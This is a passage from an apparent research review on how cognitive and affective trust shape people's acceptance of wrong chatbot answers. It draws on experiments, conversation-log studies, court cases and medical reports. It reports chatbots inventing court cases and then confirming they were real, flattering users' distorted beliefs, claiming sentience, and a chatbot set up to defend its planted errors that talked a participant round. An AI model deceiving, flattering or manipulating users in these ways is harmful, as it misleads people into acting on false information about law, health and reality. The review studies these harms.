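Only one of these studies measured both kinds of trust, and it did not count how often people accepted wrong advice. The studies that could identify wrong advice did not measure both kinds, so they cannot show whether cognitive or affective trust predicts who accepts it. None of the studies compared either kind of trust with whether people checked the advice, so they also do not show whether trust predicts who fails to check.

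General trust does seem to matter. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports Wharton School research in which people tended to adopt AI answers without thinking critically, and those with high trust in AI were more likely to do so. *The Decision to Verify* also linked higher trust to less checking, but only for trivia questions.

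The evidence on whether higher stakes lead to more checking is just as limited. Shang and colleagues found no difference in cognitive or affective trust between high-stakes and low-stakes scenarios, but people could trust a chatbot equally in both and still check its answers more when the stakes are high. Schneiders and colleagues cite research by Miles and colleagues in which people were less keen to use chatbots for severe health conditions. Some people may therefore respond to high stakes by going to a doctor instead of checking a chatbot's answer. Those who still ask the chatbot about a serious illness may trust it unusually strongly, or may have no doctor to see.

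Researchers could separate these possibilities more easily in experiments with financial stakes than in experiments with health stakes. They could measure participants' cognitive and affective trust, pay some £1 and others £20 for each correct answer, and count how often each group looks something up. But they cannot ethically give a patient a wrong answer about warfarin to see whether he takes the tablet.

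## Real use: conversation records and case reports

In everyday use, chatbots give people wrong answers about medicines, contracts and money that no researcher planted. Conversation records and case reports include real stakes and bonds formed over months, which the experiments lack. However, researchers often cannot tell which answers were wrong, and they rarely know what users did after closing the chat.

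### How often users question an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 exchanges, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some came from publicly shared conversations, and others from ChatGPT users who had opted in to a research collection. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity.

A language model labelled users' questions such as "Are you sure?" or "What is your source?" as checking, and their objections or corrections as challenging. If the user carried on without doing either, it recorded acceptance. Biswas and Lin kept the 368,644 exchanges in which the user responded to a checkable claim. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers and accepted the rest. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checking and challenging labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many such messages the model had missed.

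Someone who checks in this sense, for example by asking "Are you sure?", is consulting the same chatbot that may have made the mistake rather than an outside source.

The table shows how much more likely users were to ask for support or dispute an answer, relative to accepting it, when the answer had a given feature. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the answer | Asked for support | Disputed it |
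|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggested checking | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Contained a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refused part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Expressions of uncertainty made very little difference, possibly because users see them so often. They appeared in 62% of Grok's answers, for example. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, however, first-person hedges clearly reduced agreement. The figures for web addresses do not show that links make people suspicious, because users who have already asked for a source are more likely to receive a link and may also be more likely to keep asking.

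Only 1.3% of answers contained a web address, while about 32% seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority. The true share of such appeals may be nearer 21%, because the detection method was right only about two-thirds of the time. These appeals could raise cognitive trust without giving the user anything to check.

Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this gap arose because some conversations contained a lot of questioning and others hardly any. Similarly, in *The Decision to Verify*, most participants visited ordinary websites either for every question or for none. Whether people check may therefore depend more on their habits or the task than on the particular answer.

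Conversations with a lot of questioning were most common in technical help and much rarer in writing tasks. A programmer soon finds out if the chatbot's code does not run, but someone who asks about a drug interaction may get no sign that the answer is wrong.

The records also miss doubts that users do not type. If a user finds an answer about ibuprofen odd, thanks the chatbot and then rings her pharmacist, the log shows acceptance even though she was careful to check the answer. We also do not know how many of the accepted answers were wrong, so the 71.3% acceptance rate is not an overreliance rate.

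### Copying and pasting

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 people's chats with a GPT-4 chatbot and used a browser extension to log their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. Participants ranked equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in this laboratory study, so they knew which answers were wrong.

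In the trip task, participants with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. Those with low overreliance copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the pasted text. They also tended to read the instructions carefully before using the chatbot. In the ranking task, participants with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item, while those with low overreliance read its answer and then completed the ranking on their own.

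Pasting may be more a form of overreliance than a warning sign of it. Liu and colleagues scored the trip plans by counting the planted errors left in them, and anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors. Reading the instructions first is more informative because it happens before the participant has accepted anything.

The patterns need testing on other tasks. Each appeared in only one or two of the three tasks, and the researchers selected them from 154 clusters of behaviour. Participants had 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or lack of knowledge could produce the same behaviour. Their findings do not link this behaviour to cognitive or affective trust.

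The conversation logs are harder to interpret because people sometimes question a chatbot's answer and then accept it. Nine participants in the high-overreliance group paused and asked a follow-up question before accepting the chatbot's answer. One participant described explaining his disagreement to the chatbot, "and it convinced me". The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors. In Biswas and Lin's data, his objection would count as a challenge, even though he ended up with the wrong answer.

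### Authority and attachment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to look for something like both kinds of trust in real conversations. It used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. One rating, called authority projection, measured how far users placed the chatbot's judgement above their own, as in "you know better than me". Another measured emotional attachment, as in "you understand me better than anyone".

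The models also flagged signs that a conversation had led the user astray. In about 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and often to have acted on it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that the chatbot drafted and then regretted it. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk of such outcomes, the outcomes became more common as authority projection and attachment increased. Both factors were more strongly associated with the outcomes than the user's vulnerability or general dependence on the chatbot was.

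Cognitive and affective trust both appear to matter, but authority projection only roughly matches cognitive trust. Its most common form was treating the chatbot as an expert or mentor. But some users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, which is very different from Maria's belief that her chatbot knows about medicines.

Attachment may also make the consequences easier to see. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a friend might come back to tell it how a message was received, which someone who thinks of it as a tool has no reason to do. Attached users would then show more signs of harm even if they were harmed no more than others. Sharma and colleagues warn that their figures are probably a lower bound, because people may never return to report a regret or may never realise they were misled.

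In the conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, the chatbot seldom invented facts outright and more often agreed emphatically with what the user already thought. Earlier experiments found that agreement can raise both cognitive and affective trust, so these conversations do not show that attachment came first.

### Bonds formed over weeks

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use over longer periods than the single sessions in the warmth experiments. They ran automated classifiers on more than three million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode, most showed few signs of emotional use, and a small group accounted for much of it. Users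 like Tom may therefore be so rare that averaging over all users hides any effect of attachment.

The two teams also ran a 28-day trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The teams asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, either by text or with ChatGPT speaking in a neutral or an engaging voice. They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the study.

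Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it (β = 0.13), as were those who saw it as a friend (β = 0.04). Because the researchers measured trust only at the end of the study, we cannot tell whether it led to dependence or resulted from it.

Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used the engaging voice were less dependent than those who used text. However, people spent longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), and longer use was associated with more dependence. Comparing people with equal usage therefore leaves out any dependence the voice caused by getting them to talk longer.

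The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use. It did not measure whether anyone accepted a wrong answer.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came a little closer. They adjusted a language model to either seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of it every weekday for four weeks. The table shows how many points higher, out of 100, participants scored with the relationship-seeking versions.

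| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.34 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Self-reported reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.47 |
| Helpfulness of the chatbot | +0.22 (not significant) |

These versions made people more attached to the chatbot without making them think it was more helpful. If helpfulness is a fair stand-in for cognitive trust, this suggests that affective trust can grow without a rise in cognitive trust, even though the two are highly correlated in questionnaires. Participants may still have needed some cognitive trust to begin with.

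The rise in reliance is the closest thing here to evidence that a bond makes people act on a chatbot's answers, but it is small. The measure also combines acting on advice with using information from the chatbot and wanting to discuss problems with it, so someone could score higher just by looking forward to the next conversation. The study did not record whether the advice was correct.

Self-disclosure and reliance rose by about the same amount, which gives little support to the prediction that affective trust affects how much people confide in a chatbot more than how much they rely on its answers. Participants were already fairly comfortable sharing personal information with every version of the chatbot, averaging 68 out of 100, which may have left less room for a bond to increase disclosure.

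The topic of conversation mattered more for reliance. Participants who discussed personal and emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who debated government policy, although they found the chatbot less helpful. They probably relied on it more because personal conversations produce advice that people can act on, which policy debates seldom do.

Two further studies leave the same gap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial of 1,400 US adults, most of whom discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions. The researchers asked participants how they had acted on the advice, but questions about personal problems rarely have a correct answer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, which should be long enough for a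 bond to form. However, its outcome was well-being, and only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered both surveys.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported acting on a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships after a single 20-minute conversation. People can therefore start following a chatbot's advice without weeks of use, though a bond with the chatbot might make them follow more advice, or worse advice.

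### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Chatbot errors are easier to confirm in court filings than in most conversations because anyone can look up the cited cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023.

His ruling contains unusually direct evidence of why the lawyer who did the research, Steven Schwartz, relied on the answers. Schwartz testified that he had not thought ChatGPT could invent a case. When he could not find one of the decisions, he supposed it might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes.

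Schwartz's trust was cognitive and rested on a false belief about what kind of tool ChatGPT is. It survived a failed check, as McAllister expected affective trust to do, but nothing in the ruling suggests that Schwartz was fond of the chatbot. Trust that persists after a warning sign is therefore not enough to show an emotional bond.

Poor access to legal research explains his behaviour about equally well. The firm's database had limited coverage of federal cases, so failing to find a case there was weaker evidence against the citation than it would have been in a complete database. His testimony also calls for some caution, because a lawyer facing a penalty has good reason to say he was sincerely mistaken. The judge found that both lawyers acted in bad faith, partly because they consciously avoided signs that the cases were false.

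The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material had more than 500 entries by late 2025. Many of the entries concern people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of sanctioned lawyers. These people may have used a chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer, regardless of how much they trusted it.

### Bromide in place of salt

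*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who decided to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is toxic when it builds up in the body. He went to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, and recovered during a three-week stay.

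His doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so we do not know whether it gave him a wrong answer. He had read there that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning.

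If he received a correct answer about chemistry and applied it to his diet, he did not overrely in the strict sense of accepting a wrong answer. The failure would be closer to those in Bean and colleagues' experiment, where people often left out information the model needed. A pharmacist would probably have asked why he wanted to replace chloride.

The man must have had some confidence in what he read, which suggests cognitive trust, and the report mentions no attachment to the chatbot. But he may have trusted himself at least as much, since he had studied nutrition at college and saw the diet as a personal experiment. If so, the plan was his own and ChatGPT supplied only an ingredient, which he might equally have found on a website.

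### Lawsuits over long, intimate conversations

Affection plays a much larger part in the lawsuits about chatbots and mental health. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, note that two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, whose allegations included dependency, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". OpenAI had announced changes to ChatGPT in August 2025, including references to crisis hotlines and human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm.

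A complaint is one side's account, and the plaintiff chooses messages that help the case. Even if every allegation is true, the kind of trust involved may vary from case to case. A user who assumed that ChatGPT was safe because a well-known company had made it was relying on that company's reputation, which is closer to what Lewis and Weigert call system trust than to affection. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice after months of confiding in it may have done so out of affection, because it seemed knowledgeable, or because it was available at three in the morning when nobody else was.

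Moore and colleagues obtained complete chat logs, totaling 391,562 messages, from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship.

This fits the idea that a bond keeps people talking and makes them more willing to believe what they read. The researchers point out that heavy use could also lead to declarations of love, rather than result from them. A chatbot's constant agreement could strengthen a false belief even in a user who feels no affection for it. Earlier distress or mental illness could also lead someone both to grow attached to a chatbot and to lose touch with reality.

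These logs are a particularly poor test of whether affective trust persists after evidence of error. Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that do not change when evidence contradicts them. A person with a delusion may therefore keep believing a chatbot's claims despite clear counter-evidence, whether or not they feel anything for the chatbot.

### How cases come to light

We know about all of these cases because something went wrong. Moore and colleagues looked for people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. This made sense for a study of delusional conversations, but it means they cannot say how many equally attached users never developed a delusion.

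Public cases can make attachment to a chatbot seem dangerous even if it makes no difference to the risk. Suppose 10 million users are attached to their chatbot and 90 million are not, and a wrong answer seriously harms one in 100,000 people in each group. That makes 100 attached victims and 900 unattached ones. If half of the cases involving attachment become public, because they make striking news stories, but only 5% of the others do, the public will hear of 50 attached victims and 45 unattached ones.

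Different kinds of case also come to light in different ways. Lawyers' mistakes surface because opponents and judges look up citations. Doctors write up a poisoning because it is rare. A lawsuit needs someone willing to sue and usually a saved conversation, and long, intimate conversations provide plenty of material. A tenant who gives up a valid claim on a chatbot's advice may never discover the mistake, so her case goes unrecorded. The lawyers' cases point to cognitive trust and the lawsuits to affection, but this difference may reflect how people find cases more than which kind of trust causes the most harm.

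Larger collections reduce the influence of single stories but still lack a comparison group. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their paper on measuring overreliance, had three language models search 1,339 reported AI incidents for signs of it. They found that the number of these incidents had grown as AI use spread. The database covers all kinds of AI and contains only what someone thought worth reporting. Moore and colleagues cite Olsen and colleagues' review of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Searching medical notes avoids relying on newspapers to select cases, but it misses chatbot users who never saw a psychiatrist.

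To estimate the risk, researchers would have to choose users before anything went wrong, measure both kinds of trust and follow everyone, including those who came to no harm. If one user in 100,000 came to serious harm, researchers could expect only ten cases in a study of a million people. Counting smaller mistakes, such as a missed refund or a wrong date for a form, would be more practical because these are common enough to compare between users and minor enough that users would admit them.
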